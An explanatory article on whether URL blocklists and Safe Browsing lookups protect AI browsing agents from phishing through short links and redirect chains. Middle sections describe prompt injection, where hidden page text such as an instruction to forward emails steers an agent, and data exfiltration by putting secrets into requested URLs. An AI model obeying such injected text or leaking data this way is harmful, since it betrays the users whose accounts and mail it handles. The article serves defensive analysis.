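# Can URL blocklists protect AI browsing agents from short-link phishing?

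## Phishing by short link and the agents that open links

Phishing is deceiving someone, or an agent acting for them, into giving credentials, money or data to an impostor. The impostor usually sends a message that seems to come from a bank, an employer or a delivery company, with a link to a page the impostor controls that asks for these things. Web browsers counter this with blocklists, which are maintained lists of web addresses that someone has judged malicious. When a user tries to open a listed address, the browser shows a warning page instead. Google Safe Browsing, the list behind Chrome's warnings, is probably the most familiar.

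URL blocklists were developed for people who click a link, see a red warning screen and turn back. Increasingly, the visitor is a browsing agent, an AI system that opens web pages and acts on them for a user, doing tasks such as comparing prices, filling in forms and handling email. Short links are a problem for both people and agents because the address in the message is not the address of the harmful page.

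### One link, from message to theft

In a hypothetical but ordinary attack, a phisher copies a company's webmail login page to a new domain at nine in the morning. The page's address is long and rather suspicious, so the phisher uses a free shortening service to get a short link made up of the service's name, a slash and seven random characters. Ten minutes later, the company's staff receive an email that appears to come from the IT department, warning that their mailboxes are nearly full and that they must sign in to keep receiving mail.

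Dana, who works there, clicks the short link at 9:25. Dana's browser requests the short address from the shortening service's server, which replies with a second address instead of a page. The browser goes to that address immediately, without showing the redirect on screen. A phisher can use several redirects in a row. The full sequence of addresses is called the redirect chain, and the page at its end is called the destination.

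The destination page shows the company's logo and boxes for a username and password, which Dana fills in. The form sends both to the phisher, and the page then forwards Dana to the real webmail site, where the inbox opens as usual because Dana never logged out. By 9:40 the phisher is reading Dana's mail and looking for unpaid invoices. A colleague reports the phishing message after lunch, and at two o'clock a blocklist operator adds the link and its destination to the list.

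### Why people shorten links

A short link is a brief web address that forwards the visitor to a longer one. Shortening services, such as Bitly and TinyURL, create these links and forward their visitors. Short links were introduced to save space, since a web address with a string of parameters can use up much of a 160-character text message or a 280-character post on X. According to Odgerel, Nosyk and colleagues in *Short Path to Phishing*, the first such service, TinyURL, dates to 2002. Hundreds of others followed, some of which produce more than 600 million short links a month. Short links have also become marketing tools, because every click passes through the service's server and the sender can count it. Some organisations run their own short domain so that readers recognise the brand, as the New York Times does on Bitly's servers.

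Phishers use short links because they hide the destination unless the recipient previews it, can get past filters that judge a message by the addresses in it, and look more trustworthy when they come from a service people see every day. Short links are also cheap and hard to trace. Odgerel and colleagues describe how some services require no account, others accept a disposable email address, and free software lets anyone set up a new service. Legitimate and malicious short links forward visitors in the same way, so the link alone gives little indication of which kind it is. Defenders can't block all short links, because most of the links on these services are harmless.

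OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains why a list of trusted sites is not enough to protect an agent. A link can start on a reputable domain and immediately redirect to another site, so a check of only the first domain can approve a link that ends on an attacker's page. OpenAI was writing about redirects on legitimate websites in general, but the same reasoning applies to link shorteners, whose whole business is redirecting visitors.

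### Coverage and detection delay

A blocklist can contain an address only after somebody has found it, judged it and added it. Odgerel and colleagues drew on 1.5 million phishing addresses, spread over 312,000 domain names, from just three collections of reports (APWG, OpenPhish and PhishTank). An entry may name the short link, the destination or both, which affects whether a browser finds a match when it checks an address against the list.

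Two measures of a blocklist's quality are coverage and detection delay. Coverage is the share of phishing addresses that the list ever includes. If phishers put up 1,000 addresses in a week and the list eventually includes 800 of them, its coverage is 80 percent. Detection delay is the time from a phishing link's first appearance to its listing. In the invented case, the staff received the link at 9:10 and it was listed at 14:00, so the delay was four hours and fifty minutes.

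This case counts towards the blocklist's coverage because it did eventually list the address, but the listing came too late to help Dana, who had lost the password more than four hours earlier. Coverage alone is therefore a weak measure of protection. The delay in listing has to be compared with the time at which victims open the link, and an agent that handles mail as it arrives could open it within seconds.

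### Three ways an AI system opens a link

When an agent opens a link, the risk depends on which machine loads the page and whose accounts are logged in there. A website keeps a user logged in through a session, usually tracked by a small file (a cookie) in the browser, so whoever controls that browser can act as the user without learning the password.

Some agents, such as Google's auto browse feature for Chrome, work inside the user's own browser. McNeal (2026), in *Chrome’s auto browse feature is coming to the cheaper AI Plus tier*, reports that in early December Google extended the feature from its more expensive subscriptions to a cheaper one in the United States and India. According to 9to5Google's *Chrome rolling out Gemini 3-powered ‘auto browse’ with Google AI Pro* (2026), the model runs in the cloud but the scrolling, clicking and typing happen on the user's device, so the page loads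 in the user's own Chrome. McNeal's term for the feature, "cloud-based", therefore applies only to the model. Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* confirms that an agent working through the local browser can reach every site the user can, including those where the user is logged in.

Anthropic and OpenAI sell close equivalents as Chrome extensions. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* describes an extension, open to all paying customers since 2026, that reads pages, follows links and fills in forms using the user's existing logins. It no longer needs the user's approval for every step. Instead, a classifier, a separate program that sorts actions into safe and unsafe, checks each action against the original request. ChatGPT's extension gained similar abilities on 15 October 2026, when OpenAI let it operate a user's open tabs in its "Work"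 mode (Rijo, 2026, *ChatGPT gains control of Chrome tabs to fill forms and send messages*). It can also use sites where the user is already signed in, according to OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser*.

Perplexity's Comet also belongs here, but it is a complete browser rather than an extension, so the sessions at risk are those the user has opened in Comet. It was still current in late November 2026, when it drew a class action over its handling of browsing history (Chen, 2026, *Perplexity hit with class action lawsuit over Comet browser's privacy lapse*). OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* set 9 August 2026 as the last day of its rival browser, ChatGPT Atlas, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas retirement* confirms that it has closed.

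Other agents drive a browser on a company's servers. The clearest example is the cloud browser in ChatGPT Work, which paying subscribers can use on all but the cheapest plan. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* describes a separate remote computer that has no access to the user's own tabs, cookies or saved passwords. A user can still sign in to a site through it, and the session then persists for later tasks until it expires or the user clears it. MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature* describes signing in to two sites from an iPhone and finding that the agent still had access to both when working from a Mac. Google says its agent Gemini Spark may use either the local Chrome or a new remote browser.

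The desktop apps for ChatGPT and Claude take an in-between approach, each with a small built-in browser that runs on the user's machine. According to OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*, ChatGPT's browser does not share the user's Chrome profile, so it starts with no sessions and gains them only as the user signs in.

A fetch tool is a much simpler program that downloads a page's content for a model without running a full browser. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used agents, similarly separates browser agents from chat products such as ChatGPT web search and Claude web search, which mainly retrieve and summarise. It rates the browser agents as riskier because they can run in the background and carry out transactions.

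Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, in a version from February 2026, documents one of these programs in detail. Developers add the tool to their own applications. It returns a page's text to the model, does not run the JavaScript that many pages need to display anything, and has no step for signing in, so there is no session for a phishing page to exploit. It also opens only addresses that have already appeared in the conversation, for instance in the user's message or an earlier search result. That rule would not block the short link in Dana's email once Dana pastes the message into the chat to ask whether it is genuine, because the link would then have appeared in the conversation.

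### What a phishing page can do to an agent

An agent that reaches the same page can lose a password, as Dana did, but two other things can also go wrong, and they need different defences.

The familiar harm is stolen credentials or payments, and the agent often has something to hand over. Google's *The new era of browsing* notes that auto browse can, with permission, sign in through Google Password Manager, Chrome's store of saved logins. Several products try to keep the password away from the model. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude in Chrome* explains that the password manager 1Password can fill in a login directly once the user approves it with a fingerprint or face scan. ChatGPT's cloud browser pauses and shows the user a secure form, whose contents go straight to the remote browser.

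Both arrangements hide the password from a model that might leak it, but not from the page. If the page is an imitation, a password that Dana types into the secure form goes to the phisher, as it did at 9:25. Dana may be less suspicious this time because the request comes through a trusted product. OpenAI evidently sees the danger, since its help page says that an additional model checks for signs of phishing before the form appears, and that the user can inspect the site's address and a preview of the form.

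Prompt injection is the harm with no real counterpart in Dana's story. It is text in a page or message that a model wrongly obeys as an instruction. A person who reads "forward the last ten emails to this address" on a strange page will ignore it or leave. A model receives the page's text and the user's request in the same input, so it may follow the page's instructions instead of the user's. The injected text can be invisible to a human reader. Google's list of possible results includes private details from a user's email appearing on a public website, and messages being sent from Gmail to an outside service without the user's knowledge.

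The open sessions matter more here than any password. Browsers normally stop one website from reading another's session, so a phishing page cannot read Dana's mailbox by itself, but an agent with access to both sites can carry the data across. Developers have made such attacks harder. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 against attacks from professional red-teamers. Of the attacks that reached the model, 3.8 percent succeeded without extra safeguards and none succeeded with them. These figures come from a vendor testing its own product against attacks it had collected.

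The remaining harm happens through the requested address. To open a page, a browser must send the page's full address to the server, and that address can include private data. OpenAI gives the example of an address on an attacker's server that ends in "data=" followed by something private, which the attacker can then read in the server's log. The user may never notice, because the page need not display anything and the request may be for an image that loads in the background.

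A short link in an email cannot leak a secret through its address by itself, because the phisher fixed the address before the agent saw it. The agent has to put the secret into an address, following an injected instruction. This kind of leak therefore tends to be the last step of an attack that began with a page the agent should not have opened. A blocklist that stops the agent from opening that page also prevents the leak. If the blocklist misses the page, it has to block a second address, which may be on another domain, before the agent sends the request, because the request itself carries the data to the server.

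A fetch tool is exposed to only part of this risk because it cannot type a password or pay a bill. It can still bring injected text to the model. It can also return a summary that makes the imitation page sound genuine, and Dana may then open the link directly.

### The question in two parts

Suppose an agent, not Dana, opens the link at 9:25. Whether a blocklist prevents the theft depends on two things that are easy to confuse.

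The blocklist's coverage and its delay in adding new entries determine whether it contains the short link or its destination by the time the agent opens the link. The result would be the same for a human visitor who arrived at the same minute. In the invented case, the blocklist contains neither at 9:25.

Putting an address on a blocklist may not stop an agent from opening it. When Dana opens a listed link, she nearly always sees a full-page warning. For an agent to be stopped, the program that loads the page must check the list, the result must reach the agent in some form, and the agent must turn back instead of clicking through the warning or finding another way to the same page. An agent in Dana's own Chrome and a fetch tool on a company's server could both try the same link an hour after it was listed, with only one of them being stopped.

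## How a blocklist checks a link

Most of the delay in Dana's case came before anyone reported the page to the blocklist operator. After the operator lists a page, a browser may take longer to block it if it is using an older copy of the list.

Google Safe Browsing is a good example of both stages, and Google documents it publicly. Chrome, Firefox, Safari and Opera all use it, according to *Deep Dive into Client-Side Anti-Phishing* (Pourmohamad, Wirsz and colleagues, 2024).

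### From suspicious address to listed address

*Large-Scale Automatic Classification of Phishing Pages* (Whittaker, Ryner and Nazif, 2010) describes the system Google ran in 2009. The volumes it reports are out of date and the models have surely changed, but the order of the steps is probably much the same.

Each day, users of the list reported about 1,000 suspicious addresses, and Gmail's spam filters supplied about five million. Google took an address from spam only after several Gmail users had received it, because an address sent to only one person might identify that person. Whittaker and colleagues acknowledge that phishers could exploit this precaution. For instance, a phisher who made a separate short link for every recipient would keep those links out of the Gmail feed.

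A program then discarded addresses on 2,778 well-known sites and loaded others in browsers without a visible window, recording each page's content and its server's location. It limited how many pages it fetched from each website to avoid flooding it with visits. Between mid-April and mid-July 2009, Google received 446 million addresses and skipped 203 million of them because of this limit. It skipped another 227 million because they were malformed or on well-known sites, and ended up with complete data on 13 million.

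A statistical model scored each page using features such as the words in its address, the network hosting it and whether it had a password box. The model multiplied each feature by a weight learned from earlier pages and added the results to get *z*, the log odds that the page was phishing. The formula e^z / (1 + e^z) converted *z* into a score between 0 and 1, so a page with *z* = 2 scored 0.88. Google automatically blocklisted pages that scored above 0.5, except for popular pages, which a person checked first because a mistaken warning would affect many visitors.

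The median time from receiving an address to scoring it was 76 seconds, although the limit on visits delayed some pages for hours. PhishTank, a public list whose members vote on each submission, had a median of more than ten hours in March 2009 and more than fifty that June. Automatic judging therefore removed most of the delay after an address arrived, but it could not shorten the time before that, when only the phisher and the recipients had the address.

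Pourmohamad and colleagues tested how much blocking depends on someone reporting the page. In May 2020 they put up 490 harmless imitations of phishing sites and monitored them for a week. On desktop Chrome, Google blocked 310 of the 315 sites they reported and one of the 175 they didn't report.

Chrome is supposed to find some of these pages without a report. It downloads two small models from Google, one for a page's text and structure and one for its appearance, and runs them on the user's device. If either gives a high enough score, Chrome shows a warning and sends the address to Google, whose servers run a separate check before adding it to the list for everyone else. In the 2020 test, this had almost no effect on the list. By April 2023, Pourmohamad and colleagues found that Google listed about half of their unreported sites within a week, provided the sites did not hide from scanners.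 *Chrome can now share your clipboard data with Google servers* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that since October 2026, Chrome's optional Enhanced Protection mode can also send Google the pages a user visits.

Companies can submit addresses too. Google Cloud's *Using the Submission API* tells them to apply through Google's sales staff and to send only pages with clear evidence of abuse, such as a copied logo or a request for a password. Fake shops and cryptocurrency scams that involve no phishing are unlikely to get on the list. Google's *Web Risk OEM Program* gives a target of under an hour for blocking submissions that Google confirms. That is faster than PhishTank's voting in 2009, but it could still be too late for Dana, who clicked fifteen minutes after the email went out.

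Before publishing the list, Google's 2009 system merged addresses that differed only in part of their host or path into one broader entry, which could block hundreds of variants of a phishing page at once. The system did not do this on popular sites, because a few phishing pages on a free hosting service would then have blocked the whole service. The same exception would presumably apply to a popular link shortener, so Google would have to list its malicious short links one by one.

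### Cloaking

A scanner can judge a page correctly only if it receives the same page as the victim. Phishers can prevent this by cloaking, which means showing harmless content to security scanners and the phishing page to intended victims. *From Past to Present* (2025), a survey of detection methods, explains that the phisher's server can choose which to send by checking the visitor's network address or host name. Some phishing sites also put a pop-up or a verification challenge in front of the page, which automated scanners often can't get past.

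Scanners can be easy to recognise. *PhishParrot* (2025) cites an evaluation of 23 security crawlers, the programs that load suspicious pages. In that evaluation, the crawlers used a limited range of network addresses and their browsers looked too much alike. *PhishParrot* also cites an analysis of 112,005 phishing sites from 2018 and 2019, in which the share using cloaking rose from 23 to 34 percent over 14 months. The share may be quite different today.

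Whittaker and colleagues argue that cloaking can only delay a listing, because the more people a page reaches, the more likely someone is to report it, and a person at Google can then judge it. The 2020 experiment partly supports this. Of 175 cloaked sites that Pourmohamad and colleagues reported, desktop Chrome blocked 173, but Chrome on phones blocked only 35. Cloaking was more effective without reports. In the 2023 round, which included only unreported sites, the cloaked ones remained largely unblocked.

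This dependence on reports could become a problem as agents open more of the links. A person who notices a fake login page may report it, but an agent will do so only if its developer has set it up to report such pages.

### Looking up one address

A lookup checks one address against a blocklist when a link is opened. The Safe Browsing list that a browser stores contains shortened hashes instead of readable addresses. A hash function turns text of any length into a number of fixed length, and even a tiny change in the text gives a completely different number. Safe Browsing uses SHA-256, which produces a 32-byte hash.

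Suppose that the copied webmail page in Dana's case has this address, on a domain reserved for examples:

```
A.Example.com//webmail/%6Cogin.html?id=7#top
```

Many spellings of an address can lead to the same page, so the browser first puts the address in a standard form, following the rules in Google's *URLs and Hashing*. It changes the capitals in the host name to lower case, replaces the code `%6C` with the letter it stands for (`l`), replaces the double slash with a single one and drops `#top`, which only marks a position on the page. The result is `a.example.com/webmail/login.html?id=7`.

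Google may have listed this one page, its folder or the whole site, so the browser has to check all of these. It combines each possible host with each possible path. Here there are two hosts and four paths, which give eight strings:

```
a.example.com/webmail/login.html?id=7
a.example.com/webmail/login.html
a.example.com/webmail/
a.example.com/
example.com/webmail/login.html?id=7
example.com/webmail/login.html
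example.com/webmail/
example.com/
```

A longer address can produce up to 30 strings by combining five hosts with six paths. A short link and its destination normally share none of these strings, so the browser has to look up the two addresses separately.

Suppose also that Google has listed the whole host, `a.example.com/`. Google's *Local Database* uses this string as an example and gives its SHA-256 hash, 64 hexadecimal digits beginning `291bc5421f1cd54d`. The list on the user's device normally holds only the first four bytes, `291bc542`, called a hash prefix. The browser hashes all eight strings, cuts each hash to four bytes and finds one of the eight prefixes on the list.

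Harmless addresses can have the same prefix as dangerous ones, so a prefix match alone doesn't show that a link is dangerous. A four-byte prefix has 2^32, or about 4.3 billion, possible values, and there are far more possible addresses than that. *Catch Me (On Time) If You Can* (Bell, Paterson and Cavallaro, 2019) reports that Safe Browsing covered about 1.07 million dangerous sites in September 2017. If the list holds a million prefixes, a random string has about a 1 in 4,300 chance of matching one of them. For harmless pages that produce eight strings each, about one page in 540 would match by accident. If every prefix match triggered a warning, someone who opened 100 such pages a day would see a false one every five or six days.

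To rule this out, the browser sends `291bc542` to Google's server, which returns every full hash on the list that begins with those four bytes. If one matches the 32-byte hash of `a.example.com/`, the browser treats the page as unsafe. Two different addresses are so unlikely to share all 32 bytes that a full match can count as certain.

Short prefixes also protect the user's privacy, because Google receives only four bytes that a huge number of possible addresses share. They take up little space, with a million prefixes filling about four megabytes. The main drawback is the extra queries caused by accidental matches. Sanders told developers in *Hash prefix computation* (2017) that Google sometimes used longer prefixes when a four-byte one matched a popular address.

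### Local lists and real-time checks

Until 2024, Chrome's standard protection compared each address with a copy of the list on the user's device and contacted the server only after a match. According to Google (2024), this no longer worked well because Chrome updated its copy every 30 to 60 minutes, but most unsafe sites existed for less than 10 minutes. Many sites therefore disappeared before the update that listed them arrived.

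Google gives similar figures to developers whose programs query Safe Browsing through its API. According to Google's *Migration From V4*, a typical program using the previous version took 20 to 50 minutes to get the latest list, and out-of-date lists caused 25 to 30 percent of the missed phishing protection. The rest must have had other causes, such as devices that cannot store the whole list. Querying the server also solves that problem, but it cannot find a page that Google has not yet listed.

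Under the old system, a browser let through any address that did not match its local list. In the current version, v5, Google's *Real Time Mode* has the browser store a second list, the Global Cache, which contains hashes of probably harmless sites. If none of the eight strings is in that cache, the browser immediately sends their prefixes to the server, unless it still has a recent answer for them. In Dana's case, a browser with real-time checks could show a warning from 14:00, when the operator listed the page, while one relying on its local list might not do so until 15:00.

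If any of the strings is in the Global Cache, the browser uses only the local list, which could weaken the protection against short links. If the cache contained the front page of a popular shortening service, every short link on that service would match it, and the browser would check them all against the local list's older data. The cache holds full hashes, so a developer could check whether it includes these services by hashing their addresses and searching the cache for the results.

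Real-time checks would normally tell Google more about what people visit. To limit this, Chrome encrypts the prefixes and sends them through a relay run by another company, Fastly. Fastly can see the user's network address but cannot read the prefixes. It forwards them without the address to Google, which can read them.

Safe Browsing can let a listed page load when its servers are unreachable. If a real-time query fails, the browser checks its local list instead. If the page matches that list but the query to confirm the match also fails, the procedure in Google's *Local List Mode* returns "SAFE". Chrome also returns to the older kind of check on company networks that block the Fastly relay. An agent's browser on a tightly restricted server could do the same without anyone noticing.

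Real-time checking also takes time. In 2024 Google was introducing a mechanism that lets a page load during the check. A person is unlikely to type a password before the check finishes, but an agent might already have read the page.

In November 2026, Google was still developing real-time checks for Chrome's Incognito and Guest modes, according to *Google Plans Chrome Incognito Safe Browsing Security Fix* (Ofonagoro, 2026).

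### Lists that an agent developer can use

An agent working in the user's own Chrome may get the lookup from the browser, but a fetch tool has one only if a developer builds it in. Developers can choose from several lists.

| List | How addresses get onto it | Access for developers |
|---|---|---|
| Google Safe Browsing | Google's scanning, plus reports | Free API with a quota, for non-commercial use only |
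| Google Web Risk | Same technology as Safe Browsing | Paid API for commercial use, with a free allowance |
| PhishTank | Members submit addresses and vote on them | Downloadable file of about 23,000 addresses (Bell and colleagues, 2019) |
| OpenPhish | Automatic detection | Downloadable file of about 5,000 addresses (Bell and colleagues, 2019) |
| Microsoft SmartScreen | Microsoft's own detection | Apparently no public lookup service |

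Most companies that sell agents will need Web Risk if they want Google's data. Google's *Permitted Use* defines non-commercial as "not for sale or revenue generating purposes", which excludes a paid product unless the company has a separate agreement. If the developer sends the full address, Google Cloud's *Web Risk* offers 100,000 free lookups a month and charges $0.50 per 1,000 after that. An agent service that opened ten million pages a month would pay $4,950.

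Sending only hash prefixes costs $50 per 1,000 queries, a hundred times as much. Querying the server for each of ten million pages would cost at least $500,000 a month. The service could instead download the list for free and query the server only after a prefix match. At the rate of accidental matches calculated above, it would make about 18,500 queries a month and pay around $930. This arrangement is the cheapest and keeps nearly all addresses private, but it has the same delay as a local list.

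Privacy is a particular concern for agents that handle email, because links in messages often contain codes that identify the recipient or reset a password. The free API also accepts full addresses, but Google's *Terms of Service* allow Google to share these with third parties and use them to improve its products. The terms also forbid developers from blocking a page based on Google's list unless the program has received an update within the past thirty minutes, so an agent service can't rely on a list it downloads once a day.

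Many fetch tools keep no data between tasks. For such programs, Google's *No Storage Real Time Mode* describes a version of the lookup in which the program queries the server about every address instead of keeping a local list. This is simple to build and uses current data, but Google's *How To Guides* warn that it is slower and uses more of the developer's quota.

PhishTank and OpenPhish are much smaller and probably work best as supplements. When Bell and colleagues studied them, both updated hourly and came as files of complete addresses, so a developer could search them without revealing anything to the operator. *PhishTime* compared three major browser blocklists: SmartScreen, Safe Browsing and Opera's list. A developer who wants SmartScreen's verdicts probably has to run the agent in Microsoft's Edge browser.

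## What redirects and shortening services change

A short link and its destination need separate lookups, so a blocklist's ability to stop an agent depends on how the redirect works and which addresses the program checks.

The shortening service can also stop the agent, because every visitor must pass through its server. If the service deactivates a link, the link stops working even for a fetch tool that never checks a blocklist.

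### Three kinds of redirect

Odgerel and colleagues describe three ways shortening services forward a visitor. Most services use a server-side redirect. The server replies with a status code beginning with 3, such as 301 ("Moved Permanently") or 302 ("Found"), and a line labelled "Location" with the next address. The browser requests that address before it displays anything.

With an HTML refresh, the server returns a web page containing a tag that gives the next address and how many seconds to wait. The wait can be zero, but some services use a longer one to show the destination or an advertisement. A server can put the same instruction in a "Refresh" line at the start of its reply.

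A JavaScript redirect is a short script in the page that sends the browser to another address. The script can choose the address based on a condition, or wait before redirecting. On one service, Lav Linket Kortere, it waits 15 seconds.

Most programs that download web pages follow server-side redirects by default. Following an HTML refresh takes a little more code, because the program has to find the tag and request the address itself. Odgerel and colleagues detected both kinds with a plain Python program, but for JavaScript redirects they had to automate a real browser.

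A fetch tool that does not run JavaScript, such as Anthropic's, would therefore stop at the shortening service's own page. This keeps the phishing page away from the model, but a model that receives only an advertisement or a nearly empty page might wrongly tell Dana that the link is harmless.

Some services show a preview page with a button the visitor must click to continue, and a few require a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to block automated programs. Odgerel and colleagues' program could not get past either. A browsing agent can click a button, so it may open pages that a blocklist operator's scanner never loaded.

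### Which address gets checked

Suppose the phisher puts Dana's link through a second shortening service. The redirect chain now has three addresses: the short link in the email, a second short link and the copied login page. The result of a lookup depends on which of these the blocklist contains.

| Address on the blocklist | Program checks only the first address | Program checks only the destination | Program checks every address |
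|---|---|---|---|
| Short link in the email | Match | No match | Match |
| Second short link | No match | No match | Match |
| Login page | No match | Match | Match |

Checking only the first address is an easy mistake for a developer to make, since that is the address in the message.

In *Misdirection of Trust*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) took addresses that were already on public blocklists, confirmed that online checkers flagged them, then shortened them and submitted only the short links. The short links got past Google Safe Browsing, Spamhaus (a widely used spam blocklist) and VirusTotal, which combines the verdicts of more than 70 scanners. One VirusTotal scanner still gave a warning after the first shortening, but none did after the second.

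The test resembles what happens when an agent's developer sends Google the address from an email, gets no match and lets the agent open the link. Chrome might still have shown a warning for these pages, because a browser following the link can also look up the destination.

A program that checks only the destination has to follow the redirects to find it, so it may contact the phisher's server before it can check anything. The phisher can then see from the server's log that someone opened the link and, if each recipient got a different link, who it was.

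Looking up every address before requesting it is safer. A browser can do this because it makes each request itself. The developer of a fetch tool can turn off automatic redirects and have the tool look up each new address, requesting it only if there is no match. At the Web Risk prices given earlier, three lookups instead of one would raise the cost from $0.50 to $1.50 per 1,000 links, which is unlikely to deter anyone.

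The lookups also have to cover the requests the agent itself makes. If a separate program expands the short link in advance, the phisher's server may send that program to a harmless page, then send the agent to the phishing page a minute later.

Checking every redirect in a short link's chain can still miss a phishing page. *A Large-Scale Analysis of Phishing Websites Hosted on Free Web Hosting Domains* (2022) describes 539 pages on Google Sites, Google's free website builder, that asked for no password and had only a button leading to a phishing page on another domain. A short link to one of these pages redirects to Google Sites, where the chain ends. If the agent then clicks the button, it starts a new chain that a program would miss if it checked only the link from the email.

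### The listing dilemma

A blocklist operator that finds a malicious short link can list that one link or the shortening service's whole domain. Listing the domain would block every phishing link on the service, but also all the legitimate ones. Listing only the malicious link keeps the legitimate ones working, but the phisher can replace it in seconds.

The services that phishers use most are too popular to block outright. Eight of the ten most abused services in Odgerel and colleagues' data were among the 7,000 highest-ranked domains on the web. The researchers also saw a registry suspend the domain of a legitimate European shortening service for about 24 hours in late 2024, breaking all its links. The service had malicious links at the time, but the reason for the suspension is unknown. Another service, tny.im, closed after complaints about abuse overwhelmed its hosting company, which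 told it to move elsewhere.

Blocking a whole domain makes more sense for a service with few honest users. X's *Our approach to blocking links* (2020) lists shortening services "primarily used to mislead or deceive people" among the links X may restrict. This policy would not cover TinyURL or Bitly.

Replacing a blocked link takes little work. According to *The 6 URL Shorteners You Didn't Know Were Helping Hackers*, by the email security company Cofense, the service t.ly lets programs create links in bulk and offers a five-day free trial of its paid plans. Phishers can also change services. In Odgerel and colleagues' data, use of Rebrandly rose sharply in October 2024 during a campaign that imitated Facebook, and phishers used q-r.to heavily only between July and November. Cofense saw t.ly more than any other service between July 2024 and June 2025, while Odgerel and colleagues ranked it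 tenth.

Listing the destination page partly avoids the dilemma. Maggi, Frossi and colleagues (2013), in *Two Years of Short URLs Internet Measurement*, counted 3,806 short links to 920 phishing pages, or about four links per page. If the browser or agent checks the destination against the blocklist, one entry covers every short link to that page, including those the phisher has not made yet. To get around the entry, the phisher has to move the page, which is usually more trouble than making another short link.

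Odgerel and colleagues recommend reporting the short link to the shortening service first, and the destination separately to the company that hosts the page or registered its domain. The service can disable one link without affecting any others, which a block on the service's domain can't do.

### How many listed addresses are short links

Odgerel and colleagues collected 1.5 million phishing addresses between December 2023 and December 2024. Only about 1 percent of them, 15,900, were short links, and these came from 293 shortening services. An earlier study they cite found a similar share, 1.45 percent, among addresses listed in 2016 and 2017.

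Short links may appear in more than 1 percent of phishing messages. The 1 percent is a share of blocklist entries, and when someone reports a short link, the list may record its destination instead. Suppose that 20 of every 100 phishing messages contained a short link and that the lists recorded the destination for 19 of those 20. Only one entry in 100 would then be a short link. These numbers are invented, and how often lists record the destination instead is unknown.

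The count also depends on recognising which domains belong to shortening services. Odgerel and colleagues started with 211 known services and trained a model to find others. The best clue was that links of the same form on one domain led to many unrelated websites. The model picked out 195 candidates, and the researchers confirmed 177 of them by hand. However, the model needed at least 100 addresses from a domain in the Internet Archive, which stores copies of old web pages. Only 11,800 of the roughly 100,000 domains they checked had that many, so the count probably leaves out many new or little-used services. It also excludes services that companies run only for their own links.

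Short links appear to be common in at least some kinds of fraud. *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* (2026), an analysis of mobile messaging scams using data from Reddit, found "widespread reliance" on shortening services, especially Bitly and Cuttly. *An Overview of 7726 User Reports* (Agarwal, Suarez-Tangil and Vasek, 2025) notes that older collections of scam texts do not include the addresses to which links redirected, and that the links no longer work. Researchers therefore can't easily match the short links in messages to the destinations on blocklists.

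TinyURL was the most abused service within the 1 percent, but its exact share is uncertain. Odgerel and colleagues report 1,498 TinyURL links, or 12.9 percent of the total, but the other services' figures imply a total of about 15,100 links, which would make TinyURL's share 9.9 percent. Two digits were probably swapped, since 1,948 links would be 12.9 percent. TinyURL ranks first with either count.

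Bitly accounted for about 8 percent of the short phishing links. Odgerel and colleagues cite an industry report in which Bitly accounted for half of all such links in 2016. They suggest that Bitly's improved detection may explain the fall. If so, much of the abuse may have moved to other services.

### Checks when a link is created

A shortening service can first stop a phishing link when someone creates it. Maggi and colleagues tested this in 2011 by submitting addresses already known to be malicious. Their results are too old to describe any service today, but the weakness they found is still relevant.

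Researchers submitted 10,000 phishing addresses to five shortening services, which accepted 90 percent of them. Bitly accepted every address it received but flagged nearly all of the malicious links when someone later opened them. The strictest service, migre.me, still accepted 63 percent.

They then created 15,000 short links to harmless pages, waited three days and made the pages redirect to malicious sites. None of the services detected the change. One of them, durl.me, stopped visitors, but only because it showed a preview page for every link, safe or not. When the researchers repeated the experiments in April 2012, the results were much the same.

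A shortening service cannot solve this problem by checking the page only when the link is created, because the phisher can change the page afterwards and keep the same short link. The service has to check again later. According to Odgerel and colleagues, Cuttly now compares the destination with blocklists before it redirects a visitor. This would catch a page that someone had listed since the link was made, but not a page that had turned malicious an hour earlier and that nobody had reported.

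Chained short links cause a similar difficulty. When a short link points to another service's short link, the first service has to follow the rest of the chain to judge the link, and the final page can still change.

### Brands' own short links

Some companies, including Amazon and Yelp, run shortening services on their own short domains. These services are supposed to accept only links to pages the company trusts, so their short links look safer than ones from TinyURL.

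Zhang and colleagues found 88 of these services by examining 130 million URLs posted on Twitter, Facebook and the Chinese network Weibo. They then searched 377 of the companies' Android apps and found 50 functions that create short links. They could make 22 of these functions produce a short link to an outside page. Amazon, Huawei and Yelp were among the companies affected.

The most common fault was a careless comparison of the submitted domain with the list of permitted domains. The fault in Huawei's service was that it accepted Bitly links. Anyone can make a Bitly link to any page, so anyone could get a Huawei short link that redirected to that page through Bitly. All 22 companies acknowledged the faults after Zhang and colleagues reported them, and the researchers helped with repairs.

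Their study shows what attackers could have done but doesn't measure how often they did it. In at least one large real case, which the security company Symantec reported in 2012, spammers used the United States government's short domain to send 40,000 people to their own sites in six days.

Brand links can also defeat checks that use a list of trusted domains. Zhang and colleagues tested links to an untrusted page in the affected companies' apps and websites. Four apps and one website warned users about the page's own address and about ordinary short links to it, but not about links that used the company's short domain. An agent allowed to open anything on a trusted company's domain would make the same mistake. The researchers advise developers to also check the page at the end of the redirect chain, which would protect an agent even if a company's shortening service had an undiscovered fault.

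### Checks when someone clicks

X, formerly Twitter, routes every link that users post through its own shortening service, t.co. If another service has already shortened the link, t.co becomes the first step in a longer chain. Twitter's 2010 blog post *trust and safety* explained that routing all links through one service would let the company intercept harmful ones, even after sending them in email notifications.

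In *How Many Phish Can Tweet?*, Bell (2020) found more than 10,000 phishing and malware addresses in public tweets over two months in 2017. All of them appeared on Google Safe Browsing, PhishTank or OpenPhish, but many were listed only long after the tweet. Twitter users clicked on the Bitly links among them more than 1.6 million times. Bell could not count clicks on other links, and Bitly links made up only 11 percent of the data, so the total was probably much higher.

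In 2018 and 2019, Bell tested t.co, Twitter's link shortener. It either forwarded a visitor or showed a warning page, so a program could identify blocked links by requesting them and checking whether they redirected. Over three months, t.co blocked 46 of the 436 listed addresses that Bell found in tweets, or 11 percent. In four smaller tests, each following tweets for a week, it blocked 9 of 53, or 17 percent. Bell's overall figure is about 12 percent.

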